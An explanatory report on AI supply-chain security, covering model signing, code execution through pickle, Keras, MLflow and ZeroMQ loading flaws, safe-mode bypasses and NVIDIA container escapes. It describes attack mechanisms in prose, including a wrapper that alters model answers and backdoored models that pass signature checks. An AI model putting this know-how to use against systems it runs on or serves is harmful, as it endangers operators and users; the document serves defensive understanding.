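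The main practical difficulty is getting the secret key to the victim's system. The published files don't contain it, so it has to arrive some other way, for example as an environment variable. An attacker who can arrange that may already have easier ways to attack the system. Anyone can also read the code in the wrapper that changes the answer, and Arif and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers would notice it. Their demonstration triggered no automated warning on Hugging Face or GitHub, but it only added a harmless banner to answers.

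The experiments covered 15 language and vision models and seven sets of test questions. Without a defence, the change to the answer took effect in 90–100% of cases, depending on the model. On six of the seven test sets, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, because the model still gave the correct answer alongside the banner. An operator who tested only a model's accuracy after an update would probably miss the attack.

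Arif and colleagues then tried four defences, and the change still took effect in 66–82% of cases. These figures are difficult to interpret. One defence was a signature on the weights, which shouldn't affect an unsigned wrapper, yet the change's success rate fell from 98% to 75% on one model. They attribute success rates below 100% to formatting and filtering of the answers, but this doesn't explain why checking a signature on the weights would lower the rate. What each defence checks is a better guide than these figures to what it can stop.

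| Check | What it examines | Does it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | Weights | No |
| Metadata scan | Settings file | No, because the two hashes look normal |
| Wrapper scan | Script | Partly; it can find a visible marker but doesn't connect it to the metadata |
| Prompt filter | Text entering and leaving the model | No, though it may block some altered answers |
| Comparison with a trusted hash at run time | Wrapper in use | Yes, if the trusted version is clean |
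| Signature on the whole bundle | Every file | Yes, unless the trusted signer is the attacker |

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing a whole bundle. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the specification, dates version 1.0 of the signing tool to April 2025. The specification followed in June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the specification works with any model format and lets one signature cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and even datasets.

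The publisher's tool hashes every file and writes a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest as a list of each file's path and hash. The publisher then signs the manifest, using a stored key, a company certificate or Sigstore's short-lived certificates. *Model Signing*, the tool's documentation, also lists support for hardware devices. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

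To verify the model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes each downloaded file and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. With Sigstore, the user also has to name the expected signer and the service that confirms the signer's identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a malicious model under their own name and the model would pass verification.

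Suppose a publisher signs a bundle of three files, and an attacker later changes one entry in the tokenizer. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7e0b… | 7e0b… | Yes |
| `config.json` | c93a… | c93a… | Yes |
| `tokenizer.json` | 15d8… | f42c… | No |

The tool rejects the whole bundle because of the tokenizer. If the attacker writes f42c… into the manifest, the files match the list, but the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker signs the new manifest with their own key, the signature is valid but is not from the signer the user named. If the publisher had signed only the weights, the manifest would contain just the first row, and the tool would not detect the altered tokenizer.

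A single manifest for all the files prevents mix-and-match attacks within a bundle, but not a rollback to an older complete bundle. The program also has to load the local copy that the user verified. If it downloads the model from Hugging Face by name again, it may receive different files.

### Who signs and who verifies

IBM signs models in its Granite family and tells users which IBM identity to expect. It describes the feature as experimental and warns that later changes could break it. To check a model's signature, the user has to download every file, make sure nothing has changed in the local copy, install the signing tool and run a command. The Transformers library doesn't check signatures automatically when it loads a model.

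Valid signatures were very rare on Hugging Face in 2023, and in 2026 Arif and colleagues described signatures covering whole bundles as rare on open hubs. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how many users verify signatures. The number is probably very small, since few models have them and checking them takes extra work.

Signing and checking a model also fall to different organisations. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) likewise treats model producers and consumers as separate groups. A consumer can check a release only if the producer has signed it, and signed releases may still go unchecked.

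Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format produces new files with new hashes, so the original publisher's signature no longer covers them. Whoever made the changes has to sign the new version, and users have to decide whether to trust that person as well. The original signature doesn't directly protect someone who downloads a stranger's GGUF conversion.

### What a signature doesn't show about a model

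A valid signature identifies a model's publisher but doesn't show how the model behaves. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes models with a backdoor, which work normally until a particular pattern appears in their input. If a publisher trains such a model, knowingly or not, and signs it, every hash will match. A new release can also give worse answers, or refuse fewer dangerous requests, and still have a valid signature. Finding such changes requires testing the model, and even careful tests can miss a backdoor if none of them includes the pattern that activates it.

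## Why loading a model keeps leading to code execution

An operator can refuse to run any of the Python files that come with a model and still run an attacker's code, because several common formats let the model file itself call functions when a program opens it. This happens during deserialisation, when the program turns the stored file back into objects in memory. Framework developers have fixed this problem many times, but researchers have kept finding ways around the fixes. Programs that exchange objects over a network can have the same flaw.

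### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, saves them as a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild them. Some instructions create numbers or text, while others name a function and call it with values from the file. Pickle needs these calls because Python can't rebuild many objects from plain values alone. For example, loading an ordinary PyTorch weights file calls a PyTorch function that turns stored numbers into a tensor, the kind of array that holds a model's weights.

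The format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) demonstrates this with a harmless pickle that prints a word on the screen. Its instructions are, in effect:

1. Find the Python function that passes a command to the operating system.
2. Take the text of a command that prints one word.
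3. Call the function with that text.

The word appears as soon as a program opens the file. The program can't inspect the result first, because the function runs before there is a result. An attacker would only have to change the text in step 2.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch opens model files with `torch.load`, which uses pickle. To make loading safer, the developers added a `weights_only` option that accepts only the functions and classes on an allowlist. The original list, in PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, contained basic Python values, lists, dictionaries and PyTorch's tensor types. The restricted loader would reject HiddenLayer's example at step 1 because the function that runs commands isn't on the list.

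PyTorch's `weights_only` option was off by default until version 2.6. Turning it on stops some genuine files from loading, and Mikayla Gawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, warned that files storing a whole model object would now fail. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the error message for a rejected file says users can either add the missing function to the allowlist or turn `weights_only` off, which "will likely succeed". It says to do either only if they trust the source. Even so, engineers learn about the unsafe setting just after their model fails to load, when they are most tempted to use it.

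In April 2025, a bypass of PyTorch's restricted loader became public. A malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` on. The CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-32434, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10, all versions up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable, and 2.6.0 as the fix. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out in the GitHub Advisory Database (2025) that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe. People who had followed that advice on an older version were exposed.

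Accounts of the cause differ. Alexander Lent, commenting on a Fedora Linux bug report (Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, 2025), writes that `torch.load` still accepted an old format based on tar archives, which it had no safe way to load. The discoverers' conference abstract, InfoconDB's *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, describes an attack through TorchScript, which stores a model as a program. Both routes may have existed. Either way, the attacker didn't need to get a forbidden function past the allowlist, because `torch.load` also accepted a format the allowlist didn't cover.

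Another flaw that Zhou found, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted loader itself. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two mistakes. The loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it didn't check that the stated amount of data matched the amount in the file. Both could corrupt the program's memory, which a skilled attacker can sometimes exploit to run code. This is harder than naming a function, but it works without any forbidden function. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both.

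PyTorch's developers had warned of such flaws three months before this one became public. According to the history of *Serialization semantics*, they documented the limits of `weights_only` on 27 October 2025. They now write that the option "narrows the surface" for attacks, but that memory corruption may still be possible. The manual page, *torch.load*, has a blunter warning: "Never load data from an untrusted source."

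The safer default doesn't help when another library turns it off. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, a list of the company's findings, includes a February 2026 report that Flair, a language-processing library, still called `torch.load` with `weights_only` set to False. Operators can override such calls by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, but any model that needs the full loader will then stop working.

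### Keras and its safe mode

Keras is a library for building neural networks, closely tied to TensorFlow. Its recommended format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive containing the weights and a file called `config.json`, which describes the model's layers. To load the model, Keras has to create the Python objects that this file specifies, even though JSON itself is a plain text format with no instructions to execute and so looks much safer than pickle.

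A Lambda layer can hold any Python code that the model's developer writes. Keras 2.13 introduced "safe mode", which is on by default and stops Keras from loading that code from a `.keras` file. The table lists the flaws researchers have since reported, starting with the one safe mode was meant to fix.

| Flaw | Advisory published | What the existing protection missed | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
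| CVE-2024-3660 | April 2024 | Older versions didn't check for code in Lambda layers | 2.13 |
| CVE-2025-1550 | March 2025 | Safe mode blocked code inside the file, but not calls to functions already on the computer | 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | August 2025 | The list of trusted packages permitted harmful functions within them | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | September 2025 | Safe mode had no effect on older `.h5` files | 3.11.3 |
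| CVE-2025-49655 | October 2025 | A genuine Keras layer opened a pickle stored in the model | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | April 2026 | A genuine Keras layer loaded another, unchecked model | 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | August 2026 | Some functions treated an unset safe mode as if the user had turned it off | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 |

The fix for CVE-2024-3660 was incomplete from the start. In its advisory *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center recommended Keras 2.13 but noted that safe mode didn't check models in older formats. Attackers could still distribute malicious code in those formats.

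CVE-2025-1550 let an attacker run system commands without putting any code in the model file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) showed that `config.json` could name a standard Python function for running system commands where it should have named a layer. Keras imported the function and called it with values from the file. Safe mode didn't reject the file because it found no embedded Python code. In their advisory, *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025), the maintainers told users who couldn't update to load models only from trusted sources.

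Keras 3.9 limited these imports to Keras and three related packages. But Keras itself includes a function that downloads a file from any address and saves it in any folder. A malicious model could use it to add the attacker's key to the user's SSH folder, which would let the attacker log in to the computer, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025). Digregorio and colleagues independently found a more direct attack, in which the model called an internal Keras function to turn off safe mode and then loaded code. The next fix checked what kind of object the file referenced and also blocked several functions by name.

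CVE-2025-9905 was simpler to exploit. When a user loaded an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning. The documentation did state that safe mode applied only to the newer format. But according to the GitHub Advisory Database's 2025 entry, the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The CERT Coordination Center had described the same gap 17 months before the advisory.

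CVE-2025-49655 brought pickle back into a format designed to avoid it. A Keras layer that wraps PyTorch components stored them as a pickle in `config.json` and loaded them by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only` turned off. Checking where the layer came from wouldn't have blocked it, because it was a genuine Keras layer. The flaw first appeared in Keras 3.11.0, the release that fixed CVE-2025-8747. HiddenLayer reported it to the Keras team on 30 July 2025, and a fix appeared two weeks later.

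The 2026 flaws follow similar patterns. According to the CVE Program's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), a layer called TFSMLayer could load an attacker's TensorFlow model even in safe mode, and the attacker's code ran when someone used the model. The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) rates this flaw as high severity. CVE-2026-12481 came from a simpler mistake. Safe mode could be on, off or unset, and the check for Lambda code treated "unset" as "off", according to the PyPA Advisory Database's *Keras* (2026). The mistake affected functions that developers call directly, including one for copying a model.

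### MLflow: the model chooses its own loader

MLflow is a tool for tracking experiments and storing trained models. Each stored model includes a text file called `MLmodel`, which names the Python module that MLflow should use to load the model. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this file:

1. MLflow downloads the model, if necessary, and reads `MLmodel`.
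2. It puts a code folder from the model at the front of the list of places where Python looks for modules.
3. It imports the module that `MLmodel` names. Python runs the module's top-level statements during the import.
4. It calls the module's function for loading the model.

An attacker can include a malicious module in the model and name it in `MLmodel`. The attacker's code then runs at step 3, before MLflow uses the module to load anything. HiddenLayer's demonstration, which again only printed a word, didn't need a pickle file.

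The flaw, CVE-2026-79721, has existed since version 0.0.1. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) listed no fixed version when it appeared on 8 September. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to publish or change a model that somebody else will load. On a company-wide server, one stolen employee account might be enough.

MLflow also has a setting that should stop it from opening pickle files. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* reports that the loader for models from statsmodels, a statistics library, didn't check this setting from version 2.1.0 until 3.15.0 of MLflow. Checking the setting in every loader wouldn't fix CVE-2026-79721, because that attack doesn't use pickle.

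### Why each fix leaves another way in

Pickle, Keras and MLflow files can influence which functions run and what values they receive. Most fixes keep this ability and try to block dangerous calls. This works only if every function the loader still permits is harmless with any values an attacker chooses, and in any combination with the other permitted functions.

Keras couldn't meet this condition by trusting whole packages. The developers who wrote its download function expected calls from other developers, not from a stranger's model file. Blocking that function after a report still left others that an attacker might misuse.

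LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, had the same problem in 2024. It included functions called `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`, which ran untrusted code but restricted it to approved functions. HiddenLayer found that one approved function, from the data-analysis library pandas, opened pickle files. An attacker could therefore use it to call any forbidden function.

PyTorch's `weights_only` list is much shorter, which probably explains why the attacks described above relied on other file formats and memory errors rather than a harmful function that the list allowed. But the short list also limits PyTorch to restoring the weights and a few simple objects. Digregorio and colleagues argue that this trade-off applies to every file type, because the more kinds of object a format can describe, the more an attacker can do with it.

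Loading a suspicious model to inspect it can be dangerous too. In December 2024 HiddenLayer reported that Watchtower, a Bosch tool for finding vulnerabilities in models, loaded Keras files to scan them, so scanning a malicious model ran its code.

### What safetensors protects

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by having no instruction that calls a function. A file consists of a header and the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, shape and number type, and the start and end positions of its data.

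Suppose the header describes a tensor with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the tensor needs 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The reader can reject the file if the header gives the data's start and end positions as 0 and 400 instead of 0 and 24. A missing check of this kind was part of CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch. A safetensors reader could also contain a memory error, but the format is simple, so there are far fewer places for one.

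The protection covers only the weights file. A program also needs code that defines the model's layers and their calculations. If this code comes from a library the operator already uses, opening a stranger's safetensors file adds little risk of running the stranger's code. If it comes from the model's repository, the operator has to trust that code as well. Digregorio and colleagues didn't test safetensors, but they make the same point about weights-only files in PyTorch and Keras, where users have to get the model's code separately.

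In June 2026, HiddenLayer reported a flaw in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications, that allowed code execution without an unsafe weights file. A logged-in user with permission to update a collection could point it to a malicious Hugging Face model and turn on `trust_remote_code`. The server then ran the Python code from the model's repository. Storing the model's weights in safetensors would not have prevented this. The format also doesn't protect against a changed tokenizer, an altered chat template or a backdoor in the weights.

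Some formats describe a model's calculations without allowing arbitrary functions. ONNX, which works across several frameworks, restricts a model to predefined operations. The documentation for scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models, but recommends it only for running models, not for training them further. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, has a JSON format that stores no code, which works because all its models have the same basic structure. Yet its documentation recommends pickle for some kinds of distributed training, because the JSON file leaves out settings that training needs.

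### Tests of frameworks and hubs

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied how five frameworks and five model hubs handle untrusted models. The frameworks were TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. The hubs were Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. PyTorch Hub downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its loading code without a scan or an integrity check.

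The researchers then looked for flaws in two systems advertised as secure ways to load complete models. They found six that let an attacker run code, three in Keras (CVE-2025-1550, the bypass of its fix and the ignored setting for `.h5` files) and three in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models.

Skops stores models as JSON and shows users a list of unfamiliar types to approve before loading. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one set of names but used others to determine what to run. A file could appear to need only Python's integer type while reaching functions that run arbitrary code, so even careful reviewers would have approved it. The third flaw was in a feature for generating documentation. If the model wasn't a ZIP archive, Skops silently opened it with another library that uses pickle. The maintainers fixed the first two flaws in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0.

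#### Hugging Face's scanners

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their malicious models several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face ran four scanners and showed the most severe result. Only one scanner found the attack that used CVE-2025-1550, but that was enough for the model to be labeled "Unsafe".

Hugging Face labelled the two malicious Skops models that exploited the misleading type list "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format and it treated the absence of a warning as a good result. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model". Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, however, were labelled "Unsafe". One scanner recognised pickles by file name, so it detected a malicious pickle ending in `.pkl` but missed the same file ending in `.skops`.

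These tests used only a handful of files, too few to estimate the scanners' error rate. Hugging Face and its partners may also have improved the scanners since. But it was a mistake to label files "Safe" when the scanners couldn't read them, because a failed scan provides no evidence that a file is safe.

#### What users expected

The researchers also surveyed 62 people and analysed the answers of the 53 who had shared or loaded models. They didn't tell participants that the study was about security. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short scripts that load a shared model.

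| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Safe mode removed most participants' concern about malicious code, although researchers had repeatedly got around it. The PyTorch setting reassured them less, even though it is stricter. This may be because its name is less reassuring, and because the survey told participants they would have to supply the model's code separately, which might reasonably have made them cautious. Of the 53 participants, 39 said a scanner would make them more comfortable loading models from a hub such as Hugging Face.

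The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The difference between the two Keras scripts is more reliable because the same people rated both and only the setting changed.

#### Downloads of old versions

The study's download figures cover only Keras, from 5 to 26 March 2025, the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0. That version, which fixed CVE-2025-1550, was the most downloaded. Two versions from 2023 came next, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. No other 3.x version reached 500,000. These figures are less alarming than Help Net Security's news article about the study, *When loading a model means loading an attacker*, which states that people downloaded older framework versions far more often than newer ones with security fixes.

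Many people were clearly still installing old versions, but the figures don't show how many were at risk. The advisories for CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9905 list only versions from 3.0.0 onwards as affected. The 2023 versions are also vulnerable because their safe mode doesn't check older formats, but this matters only to users who load models from people they don't trust.

### Is an untrusted model an untrusted program?

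Google, which maintains TensorFlow, argues that users should expect a model to run code. TensorFlow's security policy states that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to running untrusted code", so Google didn't consider CVE-2024-3660 a vulnerability. Its security team later declined to classify it as a vulnerability that safe mode is ignored when `.h5` files are loaded. The team told Digregorio and colleagues that truly safe loading "isn't really possible" in Python, advised people not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection, and conceded that "safe mode" was perhaps a poor name.

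The CERT Coordination Center disagreed about CVE-2024-3660 and published its advisory anyway, to give users a clear reason to update. It argued that many newcomers download models from public hubs without knowing TensorFlow's policy. They may assume that a trusted library runs only its own code and that a model only calculates an answer. The center asked framework developers to bring their software closer to what these users expect.

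Google is right about formats that can call arbitrary functions, and the history of Keras supports its pessimism. That is a good reason to avoid the word "safe", but it doesn't justify ignoring bypasses. Developers who see `safe_mode=True` have been told that the setting makes loading safer, and the survey suggests that most will believe it. The Keras maintainers were more practical than Google's security team. They extended safe mode to cover `.h5` files when the researchers contacted them directly.

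Whether maintainers call a bypass a vulnerability also affects who hears about it. Digregorio and colleagues found that someone had reported another unsafe use of pickle in Keras in February 2024, apparently without success. The developers fixed it in January 2025 but issued no advisory or CVE number, so audits of installed versions couldn't have warned anyone about it.

Operators who need a model in an unsafe format can reduce the risk by opening it in an isolated container with no network access, passwords or tokens, then saving the weights as safetensors. Malicious code could still run in the container and tamper with the weights, but it would have no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. The production system then opens only the converted file, using model code from a library the operator already trusts. Isolation matters because a malicious model can attack the converter,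 as HiddenLayer showed with Hugging Face's conversion service.

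## Incomplete fixes, copied code and the effect of frequent releases

Unsafe loading came back in Keras when one attack bypassed an earlier fix and another used a layer that the fixes had never covered. People call both "recurring vulnerabilities", but the term can refer to four kinds of problem, each of which needs a different remedy.

Suppose version 2.0 of a serving engine fixes a flaw that let strangers run code by sending the engine a pickle. The flaw could recur in any of these ways:

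- The developers add a feature in version 2.3 that also opens pickles from the network. This is a new instance of a known class of flaw. The flawed code has its own history, and versions before 2.3 don't contain it.
- Version 2.0 blocks the reported attack, but a slightly different message still reaches the same pickle call. This is a bypass of an incomplete fix, and it works on version 2.0 as well as on earlier ones.
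- The developers of another engine copied the file before the fix and still have the old code. A comment naming the source, long runs of identical lines or the commit history can prove the copying.
- Somebody restores an old file in version 2.4 and undoes the fix by mistake. Programmers call this a regression. Versions 2.0 to 2.3 resist the original attack, and 2.4 doesn't.

The list of affected versions in an advisory is the quickest evidence, but its accuracy depends on the testing behind it. The source history is more reliable because it shows who wrote the flawed lines and when. An automatic test that repeats the original attack before every release will catch a regression, but it will probably miss a bypass or a new instance, and it does not protect another project's copy of the code.

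### ShadowMQ: one unsafe function in six projects

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo were studying Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Llama Stack passed messages between programs using the ZeroMQ library, whose `recv_pyobj` function receives a message and opens it as a pickle. Llama Stack called this function on a network connection that didn't authenticate senders, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine.

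*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that Oligo then found nearly the same code in other software for running models. The table shows the situation in November 2025.

| Project | CVE number | Reported or fixed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON instead of pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A newer, safe engine became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Messages need a valid HMAC |
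| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack, a data format, instead of pickle |
| SGLang | None | – | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | – | None |

JSON and msgpack remove the cause, because a message in either format contains only data and can't specify a function to call. An HMAC, the keyed hash described earlier, limits whose messages the server accepts, but if the server still loads those messages as pickles, anyone who steals the key can run code. vLLM's fix presumably doesn't help an operator who switches back to the old engine.

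The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky also writes that Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but offers no comparable evidence for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM. Their developers may have copied the code too, or they may have independently chosen the same convenient function, since its documentation gave them little warning. The dates in the table don't settle this, because they show when Oligo reported the flaws or the projects fixed them, not when developers wrote the code.

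Fixing the original code doesn't fix copies of it. When vLLM changed its engine, SGLang's adapted file stayed the same until SGLang's developers changed it. SGLang operators also had little chance of learning about the flaw, because it had no separate CVE number for SGLang and an audit wouldn't have matched vLLM's advisory to an SGLang installation.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the number of vulnerable AI systems is unknown.

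#### More pickles in SGLang

Four months later, SGLang had the same problem in other parts of its code. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published three flaws in the project. Two let an attacker run code by sending a pickle over ZeroMQ without logging in. CVE-2026-3059 was in the module for generating images and other media, and CVE-2026-3060 was in a system for splitting work between machines. An operator was at risk only if one of these features was on and the attacker could reach its port. The third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, was in a script that replayed crash records and opened a pickle from a file.

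*CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected by the first of these flaws. If that range is right, the flaw was introduced in 0.5.5 and wasn't left over from the file adapted from vLLM. It would be a new instance of a known class of flaw, in a project whose maintainers had already acknowledged Oligo's analysis.

When Orca Security published these findings, it wrote that the maintainers hadn't responded and that no patch existed. By 7 April, CERT/CC had listed version 0.5.10 as the fix. It also advised projects to stop using pickle altogether, which would fix the current instances and prevent new ones.

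### NVIDIA's incomplete fix

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU driver, is a clearer case of an incomplete fix. Wiz found a flaw in it, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container image take over the host machine. NVIDIA released a patch in September 2024. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) gives the patched version as 1.16.2.

The flaw was in a compatibility feature. Some images include their own copies of NVIDIA's libraries, and the toolkit made these available in the container's main library folder:

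1. The toolkit looked in a folder inside the image and recorded the path of each library it found.
2. It attached the first library to the main folder.
3. It did the same with the next one, relying on the path it had recorded at step 1.

The toolkit did all this from the host, with the host's permissions, but the image's maker controlled the folder. Wiz built an image in which step 2 changed the folder's contents. By step 3, the recorded path led to a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to the host's entire file system. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

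The container could read the host's files but not change them. However, it could also send commands to the host's Docker software and use them to start a new container with full control of the machine. On some cloud services, Wiz could have taken over a whole group of machines shared by several customers.

NVIDIA's first patch restricted cases where the path was a symbolic link, but it didn't close the gap between checking a path and using it. Yupeng (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-23359* that an attacker could still exploit this gap by using storage shared between containers to change the path at the right moment.

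According to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, the company's researchers found the remaining flaw while reviewing the patch in October 2024. Yupeng credits Lei Wang of Huawei with finding it, while Wiz credits NVIDIA's own security team. Wiz held back the technical details of the original flaw because the patch was incomplete. The bypass received its own number, CVE-2025-23359, on 12 February 2025. For more than four months, operators who had promptly installed the first fix were still vulnerable, and an audit would have listed CVE-2024-0132 as fixed.

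With the second fix, in version 1.17.4, the toolkit no longer attaches the image's libraries by default, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). This removes the risky operation instead of adding another check to it, but applications that relied on the old behaviour may stop working. NVIDIA therefore included a setting that restores the old behaviour, and warned that it also restores the vulnerability. An operator could turn the setting on to repair a broken application and undo the fix without installing anything.

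#### A third way out of the container

In July 2025 Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described another container escape in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. A helper program that ran on the host with full privileges accepted environment variables from the container image. An attacker could include a malicious library in the image and set a variable that made the helper load it.

The helper was also meant to make NVIDIA's libraries compatible, but the mistake was different, and the attack didn't need a symbolic link or a race condition. This flaw was a new instance of a known class, not a second bypass. It had a severity score of 9.0, the same as the first flaw.

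Such a history can make it hard for operators to stay protected. Yupeng and NVIDIA had both pointed out that the second flaw didn't affect systems using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of giving containers access to hardware. But operators who switched to CDI for protection were vulnerable to the third flaw in every version up to 1.17.7. In the toolkit's older mode, the third flaw affected only versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7. An operator using that mode with default settings was safe from all three flaws on 1.17.4 but became vulnerable again by upgrading to 1.17.5.

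### The same mistake without copied code

Projects can also share a flaw because they do the same job. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two programs for training language models further. One of them, LLaMA-Factory, let a user enter the location of an adapter, then opened the adapter with PyTorch's `torch.load` without a safe setting. An attacker could enter the location of a malicious file on Hugging Face.

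Another program, ms-swift, had the same weakness but different code. It put the user's text into a command and started a separate process, which eventually called `torch.load`. A tool that searches for copied lines would have found no match, and one that follows direct calls between functions could have stopped at the command without reaching `torch.load`.

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope, a system of AI agents that looks for such cases. One agent summarises how a known attack works and identifies which parts of another project do a similar job. A second inspects those parts, and a third tries to confirm the flaw by running a test attack. Given eight known flaws and 20 projects, the system reported 31 candidates, and the researchers judged 24 of them correct. Most of the seven false alarms involved code that was powerful by design, such as a notebook that runs whatever its authorised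 user types.

InfraScope also missed 45 flaws, mainly because it didn't search the right files. Counting a separate test on the agent program OpenClaw, it found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, 11 of which maintainers had acknowledged. This is good evidence that one disclosure can help uncover flaws elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers chose the starting flaws and the targets.

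Ordinary bugs follow a similar pattern. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) compared five engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM, and identified 28 root causes. The mix of causes and symptoms was correlated across engines, with coefficients above 0.5, even though the engines work differently inside. Most bugs aren't security flaws, but the result suggests that developers solving the same problem tend to make mistakes in similar places.

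HiddenLayer reported that any logged-in user of the ChromaDB database who knew a collection's identifier could read or change it, even if it belonged to another customer. The same flaw was in ChromaDB's separate Rust codebase, under its own CVE number. Code can't be copied directly from one programming language to another, so the developers either carried over the design or left out the same check twice.

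### What the vulnerability counts cover

Early research focused on numerical libraries. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) examined 596 code changes in TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy, and sorted the flaws into 19 types with 18 root causes. The study predates most of the software that now serves language models.

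Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 854 machine-learning repositories in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They list TensorFlow first among the dependencies behind the vulnerabilities, but the list extends well beyond machine-learning code and includes the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. The most frequent problems were denial of service (making a program crash or stop responding), poor checking of input, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

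For newer software, Dong and colleagues collected 251 flaws in 18 projects, all disclosed since January 2024. They had enough detail on 232 to compare how the attacks worked. These were the strongest patterns across projects:

| Pattern | Flaws | Share of the 232 | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a server's resources | 16 | 6.9% | 4 |
| Bypasses of access controls | 13 | 5.6% | 4 |
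| Server fetches an address chosen by the attacker | 11 | 4.7% | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialisation when loading a model | 9 | 3.9% | 5 |

Together, the four patterns cover only about a fifth of the flaws. Unsafe model loading gets a lot of attention because it can give an attacker control of the whole machine, but it makes up a small share of the flaws.

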